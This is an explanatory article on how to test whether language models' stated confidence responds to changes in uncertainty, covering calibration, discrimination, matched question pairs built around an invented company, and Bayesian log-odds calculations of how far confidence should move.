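# Testing whether AI confidence responds to changes in the structure of uncertainty

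## What the test asks, and why calibration does not answer it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A user can ask a model a question and then ask how sure it is of the answer. The model's stated confidence is the degree of certainty it expresses in its output, whether as a number ("85%"), a word such as "probably", or a refusal to answer.

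Researchers can also estimate a model's certainty from the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. But outsiders often have no access to those probabilities, and repeated sampling costs money. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes stated confidence as the only measure available for many widely deployed models. Stated confidence is also the measure that ordinary users see.

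A simple way to examine such a figure is to change the case and see what happens to it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short stories such as one in which a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. One version adds that the pencil is not in the red box or the white box. The other says only that it is not in the white box. Both end by asking whether the pencil is in the blue box.

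In the first version, the pencil must be in the blue box. In the second, it could also be in the red box, and since nothing favours either box, the chance that it is in the blue one is one half. The two versions are a matched pair, meaning that they differ in one source of uncertainty and are otherwise as alike as possible. A source of uncertainty is one identifiable reason why an answer could be wrong, which here is the possibility that the pencil is in the red box. Confidence that the pencil is in the blue box should fall from about 100% in the first version to about 50% in the second, but the small model in this experiment often did not show this drop.

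Two hypotheses could explain how a model responds to such a pair. The first is that its stated confidence follows the uncertainty in the case, so opening the red box lowers the figure because there is now a second place where the pencil could be. The second is that its stated confidence is a habit of expression that depends on learned style, instructions or the wording of the request, so the model produces 95% in both versions because it tends to produce figures like that. These hypotheses are the ends of a range, and a real model may well fall between them, at different points for different kinds of question.

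There is a fair amount of evidence for habit. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted number words and hedges in several bodies of text and found very uneven patterns. Newspaper articles, for instance, are full of the number 100, often from people who say they are absolutely certain. The hedges common in those texts also tended to be common in the answers of commercial models, though nobody outside the companies can check whether the models were trained on these particular texts. The paper also tested six commercial models on the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The match between expressed confidence and correctness varied drastically from role to role.

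The format of the request also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of asking for confidence and concludes that the result is not a stable property of the model. But some of the inflation in confidence seems to come from the model itself, however the question is worded. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to particular components of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under three rewordings of the confidence question, three or four of the top five components stayed the same.

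Other findings suggest that the confidence figure is more than a matter of style. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helps to predict when a model will decline to answer, even after accounting for its internal probabilities. In Kumaran's experiment, however, models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only afterwards had to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was right. So a figure can reflect a model's tendency to stand by its answer and still be a poor guide to the uncertainty in the case.

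### Calibration, discrimination and responsiveness

Most research on model confidence is about calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the standard example: a person or model that reports 75% confidence on many answers is best calibrated when 75% of those answers are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

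Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, where metacognition means monitoring and judging one's own thinking. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

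A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Steyvers and Peters plot an example in which the older model GPT-3.5 reached an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions while its confidence ran too high. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, whereas a score with no discrimination carries no information. A user who learns that a model's 90% means 70% in practice can correct for it, but there is no way to correct a score that is the same for good and bad answers.

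Responsiveness is the degree to which stated confidence moves in the right direction and by the right amount when a source of uncertainty changes. It differs from calibration and discrimination, which describe a set of answers already marked right or wrong, because it describes how confidence changes between two versions of one question. In a case like the pencil story, the correct change follows from the story itself.

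### The model that always gives 70%

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence in every answer. All 100 answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the constant figure gives no way to distinguish questions the model answers reliably from those it gets right by luck. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a constant predictor like this to argue that calibration is not enough, and they propose tests of whether a model's confidence figures are consistent with one another as probabilities.

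Suppose we now remove information from the questions, so that the model gets only 40 right but still gives 70% confidence. Its calibration error has risen from zero to 30 percentage points, even though its behaviour has not changed.

Calibration reveals the error in the second measurement once somebody has marked the second set, but pooling the two sets can hide it again. The pool has 200 questions and 110 right answers, so a model that gives 55% confidence every time has zero calibration error on it. Yet that confidence is 15 points too low when the information is there and 15 points too high when it is missing. Matta and colleagues make the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence measure on a particular set of questions, and that calibration on the whole set does not guarantee calibration on any subset. In this test, removing information moves the model from one subset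 of the pool to the other.

A model can be well calibrated and discriminate reasonably well between right and wrong answers, yet still be unresponsive to lost information. Suppose the original 100 questions consist of 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones, and the model gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right. It gives 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. Calibration error is again zero, and the AUROC is a respectable 0.74 or so. If the model picks these figures from the topic alone, losing information does not change them, so its responsiveness is zero even though it does well on both conventional measures.

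Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ran a similar but larger simulation with 100,000 artificial questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers. They scored a rule that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty and ignored the answer. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, but it scored zero on their measure of sensitivity, which tests whether confidence changes when the answer changes in meaning. Changing an answer's meaning is different from removing a fact, but the simulation still shows that a good score across many questions can come from recognising the type of question.

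A model can also be miscalibrated and still respond to changes in conditions. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence when it is right on 70 questions in 100, and 60% when it is right on 40. It is overconfident by 20 points both times, but its confidence falls when conditions get worse. A user who watches for that fall gets information that the perfectly calibrated constant would not provide.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a language model, in real use on people's own devices, that is close to a constant predictor. On factual questions its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and hardly varied, and its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance. Unlike the model in the example, it was not calibrated, because its confidence stayed near 100 regardless of its accuracy.

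Stronger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. Its stated probabilities covered the whole scale, and it was right more often when they were higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

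The result for Opus rules out a constant confidence figure, but it does not settle which hypothesis is right, because the benchmark contains no matched pairs. Some of its questions are unknowable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these the models tended to report 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They may have registered that the fact was missing, or they may equally have learned to give a low number for questions of that sort. They guessed right far more than 25% of the time, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. ffrench-Constant and colleagues allow that the reported probabilities may partly reflect instruction-following. A better test would supply the missing fact, leave the rest of the question unchanged, and check whether the reported probability rises.

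### Confidence in what?

How a model's confidence should change depends on what the confidence is about. It can be about an outcome, such as whether a ball drawn at random from a bag will be red. If the bag holds ten red balls, the probability is 100%, and if four of them are swapped for blue ones, it falls to 60%. A model can also have confidence in its own answer or calculation, such as its answer that the probability is now 60%. This second confidence can stay near 100% after the swap, because counting six red balls out of ten is no harder than counting ten out of ten.

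The reverse can also happen. Suppose the person who counted the balls worked in poor light and may have counted one too many or, just as likely, one too few. The best estimate for red is still 60%, but there is less reason to be sure of it.

People mark a related difference in everyday speech. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, observe that it sounds natural to say you are "75% sure" that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, or that there is "a 75% chance" of at least one head in two coin flips, but odd to swap the two phrases. They distinguish what a person could in principle find out from what is random, which is not exactly the same as distinguishing an answer from an outcome. People can also use "chance" to talk about an answer, as when they give the chance that they answered a question correctly. A test therefore cannot rely on the wording of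 a reply to identify which kind of confidence the model has reported.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. It defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance. It also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers would confuse them.

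Experimenters face the same confusion. A model given the question about six red balls and four blue ones might calculate a 60% chance of red, then report its confidence as 100%. That is a good reply if the request was about the calculation, but if it was about the colour of the ball, the reply ignores the chance in the draw. The pencil story has the same problem, since a model that answers "there is no way to tell" can reasonably give 100% confidence in that answer. The request has to name the claim that the confidence figure applies to, or a sound reply will look like a failure to respond.

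### What a fixed figure costs the user

ffrench-Constant and colleagues list the uses that developers have in mind for confidence figures: passing hard questions to a stronger model, declining to answer, or calling in a human reviewer. All of these depend on the figure dropping when an answer becomes less safe. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) shows how badly that can go. On a hard ten-option test, where the main models it examines were right only 16% to 29% of the time, their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The worst failures came where a model's internal probabilities were spread over several options. A sign of uncertainty was there to read, and the stated figure did not pass it on.

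Steyvers and Peters add that people without expertise in a subject may be especially susceptible to surface features of an answer, such as a lack of hedging. These people are also the least able to notice an error in the answer.

A company might use an assistant that answers staff questions from a set of policy documents and sends any answer below 60% confidence to a person for checking. With all the documents in place, the assistant behaves like the model above. It is right 70 times in 100 and always gives 70% confidence, so 30 of every 100 answers are wrong and go out unchecked. Then an update removes half the documents, and accuracy falls to 40 in 100. The assistant still gives 70% confidence and sends nothing for checking, so 60 of every 100 answers are now wrong and go out unchecked. If its confidence had also fallen to 40%, every answer would have gone to a person first.

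## Choosing what to change and building matched questions

The company assistant that kept reporting 70% confidence was missing facts it needed, which is one source of uncertainty. A tester could introduce others, for instance by replacing a document with hearsay. Different sources call for different reactions, so a tester has to decide which one to change before writing any questions.

### Eight sources and what to do about them

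The examples in this table all come from the assistant's work.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Sensible reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The page about annual leave is not in the files. | Look it up. |
| An unreliable source | The only figure for annual leave comes from a colleague's memory. | Give a lower probability, and check a better source. |
| Conflicting evidence | One page has 24 days' leave and another has 20. | Give a probability for each, or find out which page is right. |
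| An ambiguous question | "How much leave do I get?", when two offices have different rules. | Ask which office. |
| Several right answers | "Name one public holiday." | Name any of them, with high confidence. |
| Chance | "Will the draw put me on the Christmas shift?" | Give the probability. |
| A further step that can fail | "How many hours' leave does a part-timer get who starts in May?" | Check each step, and allow for a slip. |
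| The model's own lack of knowledge | "What did staff get in 1974?", when no file covers it and the model never learned it. | Abstain. |

Questions with several right answers differ from the rest of the list, because having several right answers is no reason to doubt any one of them. They test whether a confidence measure wrongly counts varied answers as uncertainty. A model that names a different holiday each time looks uncertain under repeated sampling, though it may be sure of every answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a set of question triplets that separates this case from ambiguity and from gaps in knowledge.

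When a question is ambiguous, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts a response that asks what the user means or answers for each possible meaning. The model fails if it picks one meaning and answers without noting the ambiguity.

Models have not been good at telling such sources of uncertainty apart. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, gave six models 650 cases in which the uncertainty came from a missing document, an ambiguous question or the model's limited ability. The model had to choose whether to search for documents, ask the user or reason for longer. The best of the six, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 55% of the time. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the missing documents, because it tended to treat the question as ambiguous. For example, if a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the search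 returns a page about London, a model may ask whether the user means London.

None of those six models is current, but the confusion matters for test design. A model can lower its confidence by the right amount and still be wrong about the reason, and a test that records only the confidence figure will not detect the mistake.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise and remains however much information is available. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction for heads than 50%. One situation can involve both kinds. In Fox and Ülkümen's (2011) example of the raid on Osama bin Laden's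 compound, the uncertainty about whether he was there was mainly epistemic, while the uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was mainly aleatoric.

The division matters in practice because a user who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether it is worth finding out more. Suppose one coin is fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. The probability of heads is 50% for both, but only the trick coin's result can be predicted by looking at the coin. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the distinction critical because aleatoric uncertainty reflects variability in the data, while epistemic uncertainty points to gaps in what the model knows.

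Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a case much like the trick coin to show that researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Some define it as the degree to which the remaining explanations disagree. A two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin always give opposite results, so on this definition the uncertainty is as high as it can be. Others define it by how many explanations remain. Only two of all the biases a coin could have are left, so on this definition the uncertainty is close to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so in practice the estimates captured nearly the same thing.

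Uncertainty is even harder to classify in conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user has not named. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes this sort of uncertainty as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not resolve it. Yet a chatbot can resolve it by asking which country the user means. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) identifies this contradiction in a single earlier method, which labels ambiguity as aleatoric and then recommends reducing it by asking the user.

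Engineers faced the same problem before chatbots existed. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the person modelling the situation sees a way to reduce it, and aleatoric if not. The classification therefore depends on how that person models the situation. Even uncertainty about the fair coin can be epistemic, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note, since somebody who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) repeat a standard example from machine learning, in which two classes of object may overlap when a program measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second.

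Researchers disagree about whether to keep the division. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops it as often unclear and, for many practical purposes, irrelevant. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it too crude but allows that it may be an important conceptual foundation. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept it for choosing training data, and as shorthand if authors say exactly what they mean by it.

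*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) offers a replacement that starts from a decision and measures uncertainty as the loss a person should expect from the best available action, given their current beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which new information should cut that loss. Take a bet on heads or tails that costs £1 if it goes wrong. The expected loss is 50p with either coin. Looking at the trick coin before betting cuts the loss to zero, so all 50p is reducible, while looking at the fair coin doesn't cut it at all. If the rules forbid looking, none of the loss is reducible with either coin.

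The objections seem right that a question isn't inherently "reducible" or "irreducible". But this is only a small problem for a test of confidence, because the tester decides what the model can do. If the model can search the files, the uncertainty from a missing page is reducible, and the model should look for the page. If it has to answer at once with no tools, it can't reduce that uncertainty, and the best it can do is give a lower probability. So the tester needs to name the source of uncertainty that changes and state what the model is allowed to do about it.

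### One change at a time

The two questions in a matched pair should differ in only one respect, so that this difference has to be the reason for any systematic difference in the model's output. Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that changing one sound can change a word's meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the idea to sets of slightly different test questions.

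For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for agents, meaning models that can use software tools. One task in each pair is fine to carry out. The other has a single flaw, in the instruction, the tools or the surroundings, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

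It is easy to change a second thing by accident, usually length. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses several versions of the supporting text for each question. The incomplete version leaves out about half the sentences. The contradictory version keeps all of them and adds half as many again that contradict them, so it is about three times as long as the incomplete one. A model that is simply more confident when given more text would give different figures for the two versions, whatever the sentences meant.

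The remedy is to replace text instead of removing it. Matched questions also need the same topic and form of answer. If the certain questions are about chemistry and ask for a number, while the uncertain ones are about politics and ask for a name, a difference in confidence could come from the uncertainty, the topic or the form of the answer.

### One question in five versions

Suppose the assistant works for an invented company, Tarnfield Optics. Every version of the question has two lines of text followed by the same request: "Give the probability that a new employee gets 24 days' leave."

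| Version | First line | Second line | Confidence in "24 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Handbook, page 4: new employees get 24 days' leave. | Handbook, page 9: new employees get a parking permit. | High |
| Control change | Handbook, page 4: new staff receive 24 days' leave. | Handbook, page 9: new employees get a parking permit. | Same as the original |
| Missing fact | Handbook, page 4: new employees get a name badge. | Handbook, page 9: new employees get a parking permit. | Down to the share of similar companies that give 24 days |
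| Unreliable source | A colleague's recollection: new employees get 24 days' leave. | Handbook, page 9: new employees get a parking permit. | Lower, depending on how good such memories are |
| Conflicting evidence | Handbook, page 4: new employees get 24 days' leave. | Handbook, page 9: new employees get 20 days' leave. | About one half |

Each version has 18 words and differs from the original in one short phrase. The request specifies the claim, so the model cannot reasonably report its confidence in something else. When the fact is missing, the right confidence is above zero, because 24 days is a plausible allowance. When the pages conflict, the right confidence is one half if one of them is right and there is no reason to favour either.

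### Control changes

A control change alters the wording but not the uncertainty, so confidence should stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, calls this an invariance test. It calls the other half of the design, where a change should move the output in a particular direction, a directional expectation test. Neither test needs a labeled correct answer, because the tester compares two outputs from the same model.

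The tester can also reword the request for confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept 99 trivia questions and a model's answers fixed, then asked separately for the probability that each answer was correct and the probability that it was incorrect. The two probabilities should add up to 100%.

The shift in confidence under control changes is the baseline for judging the other shifts. If confidence moves four points when "employees" becomes "staff", a five-point fall after removing the fact is very weak evidence that the removal mattered.

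A change meant as a control can affect how well a model answers, so testers need to measure accuracy under control changes as well as confidence. Kim and colleagues gave models supporting text that belonged to a different question, on the principle that irrelevant evidence should leave confidence where it was with no evidence. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence fell from 83% to 69%, but its accuracy also fell, from 85% to 70%. The irrelevant text had evidently made the model worse at answering, so its confidence fell by about the right amount. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 91.5% to about 88% while its accuracy barely moved, from 94% to 93.5%, which makes it a clearer case of confidence changing when it should not have.

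### Grades and grids

A single pair of matched questions shows whether confidence changes, while testing several levels of the same change also shows whether confidence moves gradually, jumps at some point, or falls a little and then stops changing.

The levels should be nested, so that each contains all the changes of the one before. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) used five levels of a passage and made each shorter one by keeping only the opening part. If a tester deleted a random quarter of the sentences for one version and a fresh random half for the next, the larger cut might keep a sentence that the smaller one removed. Nesting prevents this, but the steps can still differ in their effect. When the answer is in the last sentence, van Buuren's first cut removes it and the later ones matter much less.

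Nesting implies that confidence in the right answer should fall on average as information is removed, because over many questions a perfect reasoner cannot do better with less information. Confidence can still rise at some steps for individual questions, and it should rise when the step removes a misleading sentence.

To find out how two sources combine, a tester has to cross them, pairing every level of one with every level of the other. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* with six levels of blur in a picture and six levels of noise in a text, which made 36 versions.

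A smaller grid shows why the effort is worthwhile. Suppose Tarnfield has two offices, one with 24 days' leave and one with 20, and an employee asks about leave without saying which office. With the handbook, the assistant answers a clear question correctly 100% of the time, but for the unclear question it has to pick an office and is right 50% of the time. Without the handbook, suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being right for either office. The assistant is then right 20% of the time whether or not the question is clear, because it is guessing in both cases.

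Ambiguity therefore lowers confidence by 50 points with the handbook but has no effect without it. A tester who tried the ambiguous question only without the handbook would see no change in confidence and might call the model unresponsive, even though its confidence should not have changed.

### Checking the questions

People should read the versions before any model answers them. An automatic process with several automatic checks produced the pairs in *AgentAbstain*. Three people then rated a sample of 100 pairs and found 94%, 96% and 98% well designed. That is a good result, but a few pairs in every hundred still had something wrong. A reader of the Tarnfield set would check whether the intended change also introduced a second one. For instance, if the unreliable source were a former employee, their memory might be faulty, but the rule might also have changed since they left.

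The versions also need a manipulation check, a test of whether the change did what the tester intended. Removing information should lower the model's accuracy. If it does not, the model may have learned the answer in training, in which case steady confidence is the correct response. Van Buuren's questions came from a well-known public dataset, and the model answered 13.5% of them correctly every time without the passage.

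*TempoBench* (2025) tested how hiding rules affects a model's accuracy. One task was to trace the steps of an abstract machine from its written rules. As the share of visible rules fell from 100% to 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on individual steps fell from 59.8% to 8.8%, so the model must have been using the rules. On another task with the same machines, accuracy fell only from 36.3% to 30.3%. Steady confidence on that task would be weak evidence that the model's confidence is unresponsive, because hiding the rules hardly made its answers worse.

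Another way to detect memorized answers is to change a fact in the question instead of hiding it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that when a small edit alters a question's meaning, a model that works out the answer should change it, while a model that is reciting will tend to repeat the old one. Using an invented company avoids most of the problem.

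The check has to be run for each model because knowledge differs between models. Liu, Peng and colleagues also used it to confirm why a model failed. They attributed the failure to limited ability if the model failed even with the right documents, and to missing documents if it succeeded with them but failed once some were removed. For an ambiguous question, they required the model to fail without the clarification and succeed with it.

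Such filtering can make well-calibrated confidence look too high. Suppose a model with no passage guesses right half the time, and the tester keeps only the questions it got wrong on a single try. Its accuracy on those tries is zero by construction, so a stated confidence of 50% looks 50 points too high. If the model answered the same questions again, it would get about half of them right, and 50% would be correct. The tester should therefore use one set of answers to choose the questions and a new set to judge the confidence.

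## Calculating how far confidence should move

A colleague's memory of Tarnfield's leave allowance deserves less confidence than the handbook, but how much less depends on how often such memories are right. If the tester includes that frequency in the question, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the right level of confidence.

### Bayes' rule with odds

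The rule is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with 7 to 5 odds of winning has a 7/12 chance. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4.

New evidence multiplies the odds:

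odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The prior is the probability that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is that probability after seeing it.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in a red box or a blue box. Ann looks and says it is in the red one. She is right 90% of the time, whichever box the object is in, so there is a 90% chance that she says "red" if the object is in the red box and a 10% chance if it is in the blue one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds that the object is in the red box therefore rise from 1 to 9, which is a probability of 0.90. If Ann is right only 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the probability is 0.70.

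Here the answer is the same as Ann's reliability, but only because the boxes start out equally likely and she makes mistakes equally often in both directions. If the red box had only a 20% chance at the start, a report of "red" from Ann, who is right 70% of the time, would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. If Ann instead says "red" 90% of the time when the object is in the red box, but also 40% of the time when it is in the blue one, her report raises the probability from 50% to only 69%. A tester who writes "Ann is right 90% of the time" should therefore make clear that this holds for both boxes.

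### Log-odds

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 10% has −2.20. Ann's report adds 2.20 to the log-odds if she is right 90% of the time and 0.85 if she is right 70% of the time.

On the log-odds scale, the strength of a piece of evidence doesn't depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online guide to mathematics, gives the example of five independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds. They take a probability from 50% to about 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The steps in probability shrink from about 17 percentage points to about 3, but each step in log-odds is 0.69 because every piece of evidence is equally strong.

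Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the same property for a reader who follows Bayes' rule exactly. The shift depends on how the source behaves, not on the reader's earlier belief, which is already in the starting odds and would otherwise be counted twice. Their formula also covers more than two options. If there is also a green box and Ann's mistakes fall equally on the two wrong boxes, her chance of saying "red" by mistake falls from 30% to 15%. Her 70% report then has a likelihood ratio of 4.67, twice what it was with two boxes, and raises the probability of the red box from one third to 0.70.

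The expected movement for a matched pair is the change in log-odds that probability theory requires between the two versions. If Ann's reliability drops from 90% to 70% and nothing else changes, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.85, so the expected movement is −1.35.

### Changing the structure

So far only the strength of one report has changed. A tester can also add a second witness or a new way for the answer to be wrong.

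Suppose Ann and Ben are each right 70% of the time, and both say the object is in the red box. If they looked independently, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since they agree, one of these must have happened, so the probability of red is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845.

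If Ben never looked and repeats what Ann told him, he says "red" whenever she does, wherever the object is. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the log-odds, so the probability stays at 0.70. If he did look and says "blue", his report cancels hers and the probability is 0.50.

Suppose we again have only Ann's report, which is 90% reliable, but there is a 20% chance that she was looking at a different object. If she was, her report is no evidence about our object, which is still equally likely to be in either box. The probability of red is the weighted average 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

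Or suppose that Ann certainly saw the right object, but there is a 0.3 probability that somebody later moved it to the other box. It is in the red box now if it was there and stayed, or if it was in the blue box and moved, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The tester has to ask where the object is now, since the probability that it was in the red box when Ann looked is still 0.90.

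Finally, suppose the text mentions that Ann was wearing a green coat. If she was just as likely to wear it whichever box held the object, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.90.

| Case | Probability of red | Log-odds | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann alone, right 90% of the time** | 0.90 | 2.20 | Starting point |
| Ann is right 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.85 | −1.35 |
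| 20% chance that she saw another object | 0.82 | 1.52 | −0.68 |
| 30% chance that the object moved afterwards | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.53 |
| Ann wore a green coat | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |
| **Ann alone, right 70% of the time** | 0.70 | 0.85 | Starting point |
| Ben also looked and agrees | 0.845 | 1.69 | +0.85 |
| Ben repeats what Ann told him | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Ben also looked and disagrees | 0.50 | 0 | −0.85 |

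(Rounding explains small mismatches in the last digit.)

The possible move limits how confident a model should be. Even if Ann never made a mistake, the probability of red would be only 0.70, and more witnesses who looked before the move could not raise it above that. A model that reads five such reports and gives red a 95% probability has not allowed for the move, however well it weighed the witnesses.

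### Why dependence is a demanding test

Compare two short texts:

- Ann says red. Ben, who also looked, says red.
- Ann says red. Ben, who asked Ann, says red.

They have the same length and differ by two words, but the right confidence is 0.845 for one and 0.70 for the other. The detail about the green coat adds a whole sentence but should not change confidence at all. So the size of an edit does not determine how far confidence should move.

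*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses a case like this to prove a general limit. If the text leaves out where Ben got his information, the reports look identical in both situations, so no rule based only on the reports can give the right probability in each. The best compromise for two 70% reports is about 0.77, which is about 7 points too high for a copy and 7 points too low for independent witnesses. A fair test has to specify how the reports are related, or at least the chance that one is a copy.

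Once the text includes that information, a model can't easily pass the test by reacting to surface features, because the number of reports, their content and the reliability of each witness are the same in both versions. A model that simply becomes more confident when more people agree will fail. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) shows that this is a real risk. Two of the models it tested accepted far more false claims when one news report became three, and ignored a note that the copies shared one source.

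Reports can also fall between copying and independence. If several people read the same smudged label, they share any error on the label, but each can also misread it separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact answers for this kind of partial dependence in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their main design, each report is right 65% of the time, and they vary how strongly the correctness of reports from the same source is correlated.

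Three agreeing reports from one source should raise a probability of 50% to about 86% if their errors are independent, 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 69% if the correlation is 0.6, and 65% if the reports are exact copies. At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much in log-odds as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. Treating the reports as independent gives too much confidence in the last three cases. Counting only one report per source always gives 65%, which is correct for exact copies but too low in the other cases.

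### Three grades of reference

All these calculations depend on exact figures, which ordinary questions rarely include. Without them, a tester can use a weaker reference, either the direction in which confidence should move or the change in the model's accuracy.

An exact probability lets the tester measure both the direction and the size of a response. Suppose confidence should fall from 90% to 70%. Measured in log-odds, a model that drops to 85% has moved about a third of the required distance, and one that drops to 40% has moved nearly twice the required distance.

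The drawback is that a question that supplies every figure is close to an arithmetic exercise. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that modern reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, calculated simple posteriors almost exactly. A model might do this well and still default to 95% when an email contains a rumour and no numbers. Shao and colleagues point out that giving the model all the figures separates weighing the evidence from estimating how reliable and how correlated the sources are. Their main test covers only the weighing. In everyday use a model has to do the estimating too, because people rarely provide figures such as "my colleague is right 70% of the time".

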